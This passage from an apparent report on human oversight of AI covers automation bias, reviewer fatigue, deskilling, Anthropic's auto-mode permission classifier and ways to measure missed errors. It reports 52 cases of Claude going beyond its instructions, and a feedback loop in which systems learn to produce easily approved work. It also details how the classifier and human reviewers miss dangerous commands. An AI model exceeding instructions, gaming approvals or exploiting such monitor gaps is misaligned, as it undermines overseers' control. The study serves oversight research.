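| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | 74.8% | 75.1% |
| People decide every case | 67.3% | 73.5% |

A second experiment confirmed the pattern. Showing the figure made no detectable difference when people saw only the uncertain cases, but helped considerably when they decided every case. For people deciding every case, a three-level signal equivalent to "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true" worked about as well as the exact figure.

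### Confirmation bias and arguments for both sides

Reviewers who know that an AI is usually right may start out believing its answer and then give more weight to information that supports it. Showing them arguments for both sides is one way to counter this confirmation bias.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people, who each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants first gave their own answer and the probability that it was right. Half then read AI-written arguments for both answers, and everyone questioned an AI before answering again. The AI had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand.

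Talking to the AI raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its original answer. Those who read both arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the arguments had no significant overall benefit. They did help on questions the AI had got wrong, by making people less ready to move towards its answer. The average shift was equivalent to going from 50% to 74% confidence in that answer with the arguments, and from 50% to 83% without them.

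In 72 cases, a participant reached the right answer even though the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the AI had simply changed its answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the participant drew out contradictions, combined information from several questions, or both. Such questioning would be less useful against an AI that makes the same mistake consistently.

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes to research each question online. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and its supporting argument, and were told that such answers were usually right. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Experts thought that each list for a wrong answer had at least one question that was likely to help. But people with the lists scored 73% and those without them 74%,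 a difference that could easily be chance. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

Two-sided arguments also failed to improve accuracy in Jain and colleagues' experiment, though they caused no over-reliance. The two-sided display had twice as much text as the next longest, so people may have ignored it. Its AI also had not been trained to argue both sides. Jain and colleagues' review of earlier work suggests that debate between AIs helps mainly when the AIs have information that the judge lacks. An agent would have such information if it could read the database logs and the reviewer could not.

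Critiques have a mixed record too. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 test of CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of code. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. Critic models that report more real faults also tend to report more faults that don't exist.

In the hypothetical workload, false criticisms could cancel out the benefit of critiques. If the agent criticises all 500 flagged summaries, it will criticise 380 that have no serious error. Suppose the critiques raise the catch rate from 70% to 85%, but also raise the share of sound summaries that reviewers spoil from 2% to 10%. Reviewers would then fix 18 more wrong summaries but spoil about 30 more sound ones. The agent could reduce this damage by criticising a summary only when it can point to a specific conflict with the report or the logs.

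### Signals that direct attention without giving an answer

The agent can also show reviewers where to look and leave the judgement to them. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people who corrected the boxes an AI had drawn around objects in street images. Half of the participants saw each edge of a box coloured on a scale from blue to red, according to how uncertain the AI's estimate of that edge's position was.

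People with the colours took 24.8 seconds per image instead of 26.7, and their boxes were slightly more accurate, with an average overlap with the correct boxes of 89.0% instead of 88.3%. The colours had no significant benefit on easy images. Without colours, people tended to adjust boxes that were already well placed and leave the uncertain ones alone. The colours reversed this, but they also made people less likely to adjust boxes that the AI was sure about, so highlighting can make the AI's confident mistakes harder to catch.

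A warning about the whole case can help when the AI is working outside its experience. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DiSorbo and colleagues asked people to adjust an AI's numerical predictions. Some cases resembled the AI's training data and others did not. People should have adjusted the predictions more for unfamiliar cases, but they treated the two kinds too similarly. Warning them about unfamiliar cases brought their answers 35% closer to the best possible prediction, endorsing familiar cases brought them 28% closer, and doing both brought them 49% closer. For an incident summary, the warning might be that the AI has never summarized a failure of this database.

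INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes a chess experiment in which Poulidis and colleagues compared such signals with direct recommendations. About 300 players, including 36 titled masters, played full games under three conditions. At critical moments, the AI revealed the best move, said only that the decision was important, or gave no help.

Telling players the recommended move improved that move the most, but they then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Telling them only that the moment was important improved the move less but led to better play afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from being told only that the moment was important, while weaker players got less.

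A recommendation can also fail because the person cannot carry it through. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that the chess move a strong AI rates best depends on equally strong moves afterwards. Similarly, an agent might recommend replacing the cause stated in an outage summary, but the reviewer would also have to correct the impact and the proposed repair. If the reviewer doesn't know the system well enough to do that, passing the summary to a specialist may be safer.

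### Asking for the reviewer's verdict first

If the reviewer is going to see a verdict, the agent can delay it until they have given their own. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which asking for a first decision reduced over-reliance on AI advice. But participants in Recchia and colleagues' studies still moved towards wrong answers after giving their own probabilities first. Everyone in those studies followed the same order, so they don't show whether people would have deferred more without giving their own answer first.

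Answering before seeing AI advice also gives reviewers a chance to admit that they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people answered "I don't know" 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying people for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. In directed review, "I don't know" is useful because the agent then knows to find a specialist.

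Showing the agent's verdict only after reviewers record their own also lets a team measure the agent's influence. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a person makes a prediction, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final decision. Suppose reviewers initially accept 40 summaries that the agent marks as wrong, then reject 30 of them after seeing its verdicts. If a specialist finds that only 12 of those 30 were wrong, the agent led reviewers to correct 12 mistakes and to reject 18 good summaries. The team could not tell which rejections were due to the agent if it recorded only the final verdicts.

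However, the gain in accuracy may be small. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal program combining people's assessments with the AI's would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and people decide the rest. Asking reviewers for their own assessment first may also make some of them stick to a wrong answer, since people in that experiment were too confident in their own information. When they were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time.

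The extra step also takes time. If it adds one minute to a five-minute review, the team's 2,500 minutes cover 416 summaries instead of 500. If wrong summaries are spread evenly through the flagged batch, about 100 of the 416 are wrong, so reviewers would need to catch 84% of them, instead of 70%, to find as many as before.

A faster option is to show the agent's verdict only when it conflicts with the reviewer's. If that happens in one case in five and a second look takes two minutes, the average review takes 5.4 minutes. Reviewers can then check about 463 summaries, and the catch rate they need falls to about 76%.

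In a random audit, the reviewer should always answer first, so that the agent's verdict doesn't bias the estimated error rate.

### Matching the display to the case

The experiments support different displays for different cases.

| Kind of case | Display to try first |
|---|---|
| The AI is unsure and the reviewer is new to the task | Selected evidence with its source, and no verdict |
| The AI is unsure and the reviewer is practised | The bare output, with evidence available on request |
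| A few parts of a detailed output are doubtful | Highlights on those parts |
| The case is unlike the AI's training data | A warning that it is unfamiliar |
| The AI is confident, but a person has to decide | A calibrated confidence figure or a three-level signal |

INSEAD Knowledge also argues for recommending an action when there is no time to think, such as when a pilot has to avoid a collision, though the chess experiment did not test emergencies. Two-sided arguments are worth trying when the team suspects reviewers are accepting wrong answers too readily, but the evidence for an overall benefit is weak.

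Most flagged summaries in the invented workload belong in the first two rows. They are 12 times as likely to be wrong as the average summary, but each has a 76% chance of being sound. If the agent had to give each one a yes-or-no verdict, its best guess would always be "probably sound". That verdict would be right for 380 of the 500 summaries, but could lead reviewers to pass the 120 wrong ones. The agent should instead show reviewers what made each summary look doubtful.

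It is uncertain how well these results apply to specialists, because most of the participants were online workers or freelancers and practice changed the results within one study. Expertise may not protect people from bad advice. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that wrong AI predictions tend to make human experts perform worse.

The AI models in the main fact-checking experiments are also old. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best mix of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. On a task like that, improving the display would achieve little, and the team should look for other kinds of cases where people still do better than the AI.

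The experiments also concentrated on judging material already on the screen, such as a sentence, a claim or a box. If a summary leaves out a second outage, the agent has no wrong sentence to highlight. It could put the log entries for the missing hour beside the summary, but these experiments don't show whether reviewers would notice the omission.

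## Keeping reviewers attentive: automation bias, fatigue and rare errors

Even with a good display, a reviewer can look at a mistake and approve it, and catch rates drift over time. If the workload's catch rate fell from 70% to 50%, reviewers would catch 24 fewer errors a week. They would still complete 500 reviews, so a team that counted only completed reviews would not notice the drop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that oversight can decay in this way long before any particular failure gets through.

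Reviewers miss errors for at least four reasons, which tend to show up at different times.

| Cause | What happens | When the catch rate falls |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | The reviewer trusts the AI over their own reading | When the AI has given its view, even on the first case of the day |
| Tiredness | Attention fades as the work adds up | Late in a session, with recovery after rest |
| Low expectation | After many sound cases, the reviewer stops looking for a bad one | Whenever errors are rare, even if the reviewer is rested |
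| Loss of skill | The reviewer can no longer do the work unaided | Over months or years, including on cases without AI help |

A team needs to know which of these problems it has, because a break won't help a reviewer who has forgotten how the database works.

### Deference to the machine

In a 1999 experiment on automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Those who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those without one. They missed events that the aid failed to announce, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted other instruments that they knew to be fully reliable.

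*Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses the usual names for these mistakes, errors of omission and errors of commission. In directed review, a reviewer makes an error of omission by checking only the sentence the supervisory agent highlighted and missing a fault elsewhere, and an error of commission by approving a wrong summary because the agent called it sound.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

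Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each then diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

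Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the flawed advice lowered scores only on the three cases it concerned, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the average includes some who did not. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it does not show whether physicians would do better with no advice.

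In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then see an AI's answer with its sources and decide again. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time.

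Within that average, physicians who thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. The numbers are small, and a persuasive answer may have made its sources look more relevant. But the result suggests that the evidence displays discussed earlier can lead reviewers to abandon a right answer when a source seems to support a wrong one.

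### Tiredness and long runs of correct cases

People are also bad at finding things they rarely see. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for particular objects. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did.

One explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before saying "yes" when "yes" is rarely correct. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, assumes that a reviewer feels some level of suspicion about each case and rejects every case above a threshold. Suspicion levels follow one bell curve for sound cases and another, equally wide but with a higher average, for wrong ones. The distance between the two averages measures the reviewer's skill at telling the cases apart. For the workload's catch rate of 70% and false-alarm rate of 2%, that distance is 2.58 standard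 deviations. In the table, the distance stays constant and only the threshold changes.

| Catch rate | Sound summaries rejected | Flagged batch of 500: errors caught, false alarms | Random batch of 500: errors caught, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 60, 2 | 5, 2 |
| 70% | 2% | 84, 8 | 7, 10 |
| 80% | 4% | 96, 16 | 8, 20 |
| 90% | 10% | 108, 37 | 9, 48 |

Reviewers therefore have some reason to raise the threshold when errors are rare. In the random batch, increasing the catch rate from 50% to 70% finds two more errors but adds eight false alarms. In the flagged batch, the same increase finds 24 more errors and adds six false alarms. However, a reviewer who has got used to rare errors may keep the strict threshold when errors are common, or when a single miss would have serious consequences.

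Triage should help here, because it raises the share of reviewed summaries that are wrong from 2% to 24%. At five minutes per review, a person reading unsorted output would see a wrong summary about once every four hours, compared with about once every 21 minutes with triage. The chance that 20 summaries in a row are all correct falls from 67% to 0.4%.

The higher share may also make reviewers too suspicious. In the mammogram comparison described earlier, radiologists caught a larger share of cancers in a test batch with many cancers than in ordinary screening, but they also raised far more false alarms. A lower threshold can't explain all of that, because under the same model the distance between the curves was 2.3 in ordinary screening and 1.3 in the test batch. The readers or their working conditions must have differed as well. A team therefore can't assume that a higher share of errors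 will only move reviewers down the table.

The 24% also doesn't apply to every case. Fewer than 1% of the summaries that the agent doesn't flag are wrong, so a reviewer who knows that a case comes from the random audit has good reason to skim it. Mixing audit cases into the flagged queue without identifying them avoids this. The share of errors in the queue will also fall if the overseen system improves, and reviewers may pay less attention just as the remaining errors become harder to spot.

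Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, likewise argue that very reliable AI agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested 36 people supervising a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes contained a defect that passed the available checks, and sometimes visibly failed. People readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and some misread evidence of it.

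One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues in an interview that they checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another interviewee became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians who use AI to draft notes, fits this pattern. Clinicians checked about 70% of the drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had encountered errors before checked more. But the survey can't show whether clinicians skipped the passages that mattered least.

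Tiredness has a different effect, because every case uses up some attention, including the harmless ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who approves or rejects an AI agent's actions. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C cases. After that, reliability after ℓ cases is

1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C),

down to a minimum of 20%. With C at 25, the 45th case gets 60% reliability and everything from the 65th gets 20%. In a set of 125 mostly risky or ambiguous actions, sending all of them to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the 64% that looked riskiest let 42% through, counting those that never reached the reviewer. More review made the system less safe because low-risk cases wore the reviewer out before some of the dangerous ones arrived.

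Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real people, so the simulation shows only that this outcome is possible. The best share to escalate would differ for a reviewer who tired more slowly.

### Loss of skill

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* described the long-term problem. Engineers automate the routine work and leave people to watch the machine and take over when something unusual happens. But doing the routine work was what prepared them to take over. Bainbridge also pointed out that the machine is there because it does the job better than the operator, who must nevertheless judge whether it is doing the job well. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a 2025 analysis by the European Data Protection Supervisor, quotes her conclusion that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

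Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

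Evidence from office work is weaker. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite accounts from developers who feel distant from the code they have to review, and a study that measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that reviewers catch fewer errors. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that newcomers may never acquire the skill, a problem that before-and-after studies would miss. An engineer who has only ever reviewed AI summaries of database failures may not know what a good diagnosis involves.

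### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user's permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people review these requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not that it concerned their approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

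The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode, an automatic check that Anthropic had built to replace most prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures give the full breakdown:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers added almost nothing. They stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that auto mode missed were evidently harder for people to catch too, much as AI judges tend to make the same mistakes.

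Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they stopped about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Testers could have grown tired, come to expect harmless requests after seeing so many, or both. Hasty testers may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. But even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands, so long sessions can't explain most of the misses.

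Anthropic also found that, in ordinary use, users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic suggests that many users click through the prompts by reflex. The 97% doesn't prove this, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were safe. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found an error. However, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, which supports Anthropic's interpretation.

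#### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the tool decides which actions to block. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Most other actions, such as running a command or reaching an outside service, go to a language model. It first gives a quick yes-or-no verdict, erring on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, it checks the same information again with step-by-step reasoning, which clears most false alarms.

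The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker could plant instructions in them. A separate check scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. People then review the sessions where something is most likely to be wrong, so they should see more risky prompts than before. But the person taking over may have paid no attention to the work for hours, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

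Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff. The quick verdict alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process, which adds a second look, blocked 0.4%. But the full process also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, it missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the quick verdict. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full process could plausibly be from 8% to 30%.

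In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a code change without meaning to let it overwrite the shared history.

#### How far the result carries

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers who could lose a real database might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

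The experiment also covered only one kind of error, clearly dangerous commands, which auto mode is designed to block. The result therefore provides little evidence about subtle mistakes, such as a summary that gives the wrong cause. And because the comparison counts only dangerous commands, a check that blocked everything would score 100%, so the case for auto mode also depends on the low false-alarm rate from the earlier test.

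Anthropic supports the experiment with data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. An AI model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may do different work, so these data are weaker evidence than the experiment.

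Even so, developers would have to catch such commands at more than six times the testers' rate to match auto mode. The testers' rate is much less informative about the reviewers in the invented workload, because reviewing is their main job and they find a problem in nearly a fifth of the cases they open. If they did catch only 13.6% of errors, they would find about 16 of the 120 wrong summaries in the flagged batch.

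### Replacing approvals or redesigning them

Anthropic responds to inattentive approval by taking most approvals away from people. Mitchell and colleagues are concerned about the same fatigue and argue that developers should redesign AI systems around the person overseeing them. They think using agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They also describe a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve fluent, confident work, developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, and training leads systems to produce more work that is easy to approve.

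Their proposals include asking for explicit verification before consequential steps, batching related actions, scheduling breaks and making sure nobody benefits from approving the work they oversee. These draw on decades of research into automation, and some of the measures, such as asking for a person's own verdict first, have been effective elsewhere. But several are new, and they haven't tested the combination on people who supervise AI agents. They also acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

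Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, while with an agent, the user has to authorise steps in a plan already under way. This difference is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it isn't evidence that they can't adapt. They also consider the objection that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human approval can't produce those advances if the people approving are inattentive.

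The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Mitchell and colleagues also want automatic checks for matters that need no judgement, and limits on which actions require a person's approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment is strong evidence that an automatic check does better than the usual prompts on clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic didn't test a redesigned review, so the experiment doesn't show that the check would do better than that.

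Auto mode's misses show that people remain useful for confirming consent to an action, which the user knows and the classifier has to infer. A short, infrequent question about consent would be a better use of a person's attention than hundreds of routine prompts. Mitchell and colleagues could object that people who seldom look at the agent's work will gradually lose the ability to answer such questions well. Anthropic's experiment can't settle this because it followed people only for single sessions.

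### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that supports warning reviewers based on a risk score. The 72 AI-trained physicians in the trial received six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average from three models of different families.

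Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A supervisory agent could provide the same kind of warning. But the researchers had planted the errors, and other models may spot planted errors more easily than ones they would make themselves.

**Fewer, larger decisions.** The gap between rejected prompts and rejected plans is encouraging, though it doesn't show that people find more errors in plans. The incident team could give a reviewer all the summaries of one outage together, so that the reviewer reads the logs once and can notice contradictions. When a reviewer approves a plan, someone still has to check that the work followed it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

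**Limits on session length.** Anthropic's figures suggest stopping well before 50 prompts, but a limit would at best have kept the testers near 17%. A limit could help reviewers more if they start out attentive. In Turan's model, with C at 25, one person who reviews 75 cases in a row averages about 67% reliability, while three people who review 25 each remain fully reliable. A team can look for its own limit by putting cases in random order and comparing catch rates early and late in a session.

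Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. There is little direct evidence that this improves the review of AI output. A new reviewer also has to learn the subsystem and may miss errors that the previous one would have recognised. Reviewers could use more of what they already know if they rotated among related subsystems.

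**Practice on unaided cases.** The colonoscopy study suggests that skill can fade, but it doesn't show how much practice would preserve it. Suppose the incident team spends 5% of its 2,500 weekly minutes on practice. Reviewers then have time to check 475 flagged summaries, of which about 114 are wrong, and they must catch 74% of the errors instead of 70% to find as many as before. Random audit cases, which they should judge without the agent's help anyway, provide some practice without taking extra time. But reviewing a summary differs from diagnosing a fault, so engineers should sometimes write the summary themselves and compare it with the AI's version.

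**Time per case.** *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue. In about 7% of 560 AI-supported assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure barely changed that share but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The comparison is only descriptive because few cases were left to analyse.

Doubling the review time for every case would be a mistake for the incident team, because reviewers could then check only 250 of the flagged summaries. If errors are spread evenly through the batch, about 60 of those summaries would be wrong, so even perfect reviewers would find fewer errors than the 84 they find now. The extra time should go to the summaries where a mistake would do the most harm.

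The same is true of a second reviewer, which EDPS recommends for critical decisions. Two reviewers who each independently catch 70% of errors would catch 91% between them, but they would review half as many cases and find about 55 errors. EDPS notes that the second reviewer can either check the first one's decision or judge the case without seeing it. Not seeing the first decision keeps the second reviewer from being swayed by it.

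EDPS also recommends including examples of system failures in training, and cites research in which experiencing failures firsthand reduced automation bias. Such exposure may help more than general instruction, since wrong advice badly affected physicians who had taken the 20-hour course. Planted errors can both test reviewers' attention and give them regular practice at finding faults.

### What EU law asks of human oversight

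The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name. Gaube and colleagues describe this oversight as a way to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate.

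An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. A tool that summarizes incident reports would usually not count as high-risk, though one that served as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure could.

The trial with trained physicians shows that awareness of automation bias is a weak protection on its own, so a provider that merely added a warning to the manual would probably change little. The Act is more concrete about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in public places, where it generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

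The EDPS's analysis explains why a formal right to intervene may achieve nothing. It examines common assumptions about human oversight and gives cases in which they failed, though it is not a legal interpretation. One assumption is that a decision isn't automated if a person makes the final choice. In Spain, an external audit found that police officers followed an algorithm's assessment of domestic violence risk in 95% of cases. Such close agreement raises doubts about how independently the officers were judging, although the algorithm's accuracy may have justified it.

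Another assumption is that people can take over immediately. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, was watching a television show on her phone. EDPS doesn't blame the driver alone. US investigators also found that Uber had done too little to keep its safety drivers attentive.

Organisations also tend to assume that reviewers are free to disagree. Poland's employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to decide how much help unemployed people received. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but performance targets rewarded them for the number they issued.

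Limiting session length would not have helped those reviewers, who had reasons to approve even when fully alert. The incident team could avoid the same problem by letting any reviewer hold a summary without a manager's permission, and by not setting hourly targets for how many summaries reviewers pass.

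## Testing the whole arrangement, including when the AI adapts to it

A team can improve its risk scores, its display and its reviewers' working conditions and still not know how many errors get through. Reviewers can catch errors only in the cases that triage sends them, so the team has to test the parts together. It also has to repeat the tests, because the AI under review may change in response to the reviewers' verdicts.

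### The end-to-end calculation

Of the 200 wrong summaries in the invented workload, triage sends 60% to a person, and reviewers catch 70% of those. The table shows what happens to the 200 when one or both rates change.

| | Triage recall | Catch rate | Caught | Never seen | Seen but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current arrangement | 60% | 70% | 84 | 80 | 36 |
| Better triage | 80% | 70% | 112 | 40 | 48 |
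| Better review | 60% | 90% | 108 | 80 | 12 |
| Both | 80% | 90% | 144 | 40 | 16 |
| Very inattentive review | 60% | 13.6% | 16 | 80 | 104 |

Each extra percentage point of triage recall catches 1.4 more errors, compared with 1.2 for each extra point of catch rate. The difference is small, so the choice depends mostly on the work and side effects each improvement involves. To reach 80% recall with 500 reviews, the agent needs risk scores good enough to put 160 wrong summaries in the flagged batch instead of 120. With the present scores, reviewers would have to read another 4,750 summaries to find the other 40. If reviewers reached a 90% catch rate just by being more suspicious, they would also reject more sound summaries.

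The 13.6% in the last row comes from a different task, Anthropic's test of permission prompts. At a catch rate that low, improving triage is a poor use of effort, because even perfect triage would lead to only 27 corrections.

### Planted errors

The team can't calculate these rates from its ordinary records, because nobody knows about the errors that got through. One solution is to take summaries the team believes are sound, plant a known mistake in each, mix them into the week's output and remove them before anyone relies on them. The team can measure both triage recall and the catch rate if it plants the errors before triage, but only the catch rate if it plants them in the reviewers' queue.

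If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 56% to 81%. At those rates, they would catch between 67 and 97 of the 120 wrong summaries in the flagged batch. Planting all 50 errors in one week's queue would raise the share of wrong summaries there from 24% to 31%, which might make reviewers more alert than usual. Planting ten a week for five weeks would raise it only to about 25%.

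A more serious problem is that planted errors may be unlike real ones. Suppose half of the 200 wrong summaries contradict the engineer's report, for example by giving the wrong time, and the other half leave out something important:

| | Contradictions | Omissions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Sent to a reviewer | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Caught | 75 | 9 | 84 |

A team in a hurry may plant only contradictions, because changing a time is easier than inventing a plausible omission. The team would then conclude that the arrangement catches 75% of errors, when it actually catches 42%. Planting more contradictions would only make the team more confident in the wrong figure.

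People who invent errors for tests tend to invent the kinds that humans make. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research agents to make mistakes that people wouldn't, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers may miss such mistakes even when they are easy to fix.

Planted errors are best modeled on real errors that reviewers missed and someone found later. The team should report a separate catch rate for each kind of error and weight it by how common that kind is in random audits. This still leaves out any kind of error that nobody has found.

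### Other ways to measure what gets through

In a blind second review, another person judges the same summaries without seeing the first verdict or the risk score. Ecologists use a formula for estimating animal populations that also works here:

estimated errors = errors the first reviewer caught × errors the second caught / errors both caught.

If two reviewers each catch 84 of the 120 errors in the flagged batch and their misses are unrelated, they will have about 59 catches in common. The formula then gives 84 × 84 / 59, or about 120, the correct total. But if both find omissions harder to catch, as in the table above, they will have about 65 catches in common and the estimate will fall just under 110. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, and the method gives no information about the 80 errors outside the batch.

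The team can also use cases whose answers experts know but reviewers don't. AI safety researchers call this sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between the reviewers' and the experts'. The incident team could choose old outages whose causes are known from a full investigation, then give reviewers only the first report and the AI's summary. The results may not carry over to ordinary work, since people investigate serious outages more often than minor ones, and some outages are never clearly explained. The overseen system may also have been trained on the published findings.

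Waiting for later events to reveal errors avoids using artificial cases, but only some errors cause visible trouble. If 30 of the 116 uncorrected summaries lead to a problem that somebody traces back to the summary, the team will know of 114 errors, 84 of which reviewers caught, and will conclude that reviewers caught 74% of errors.

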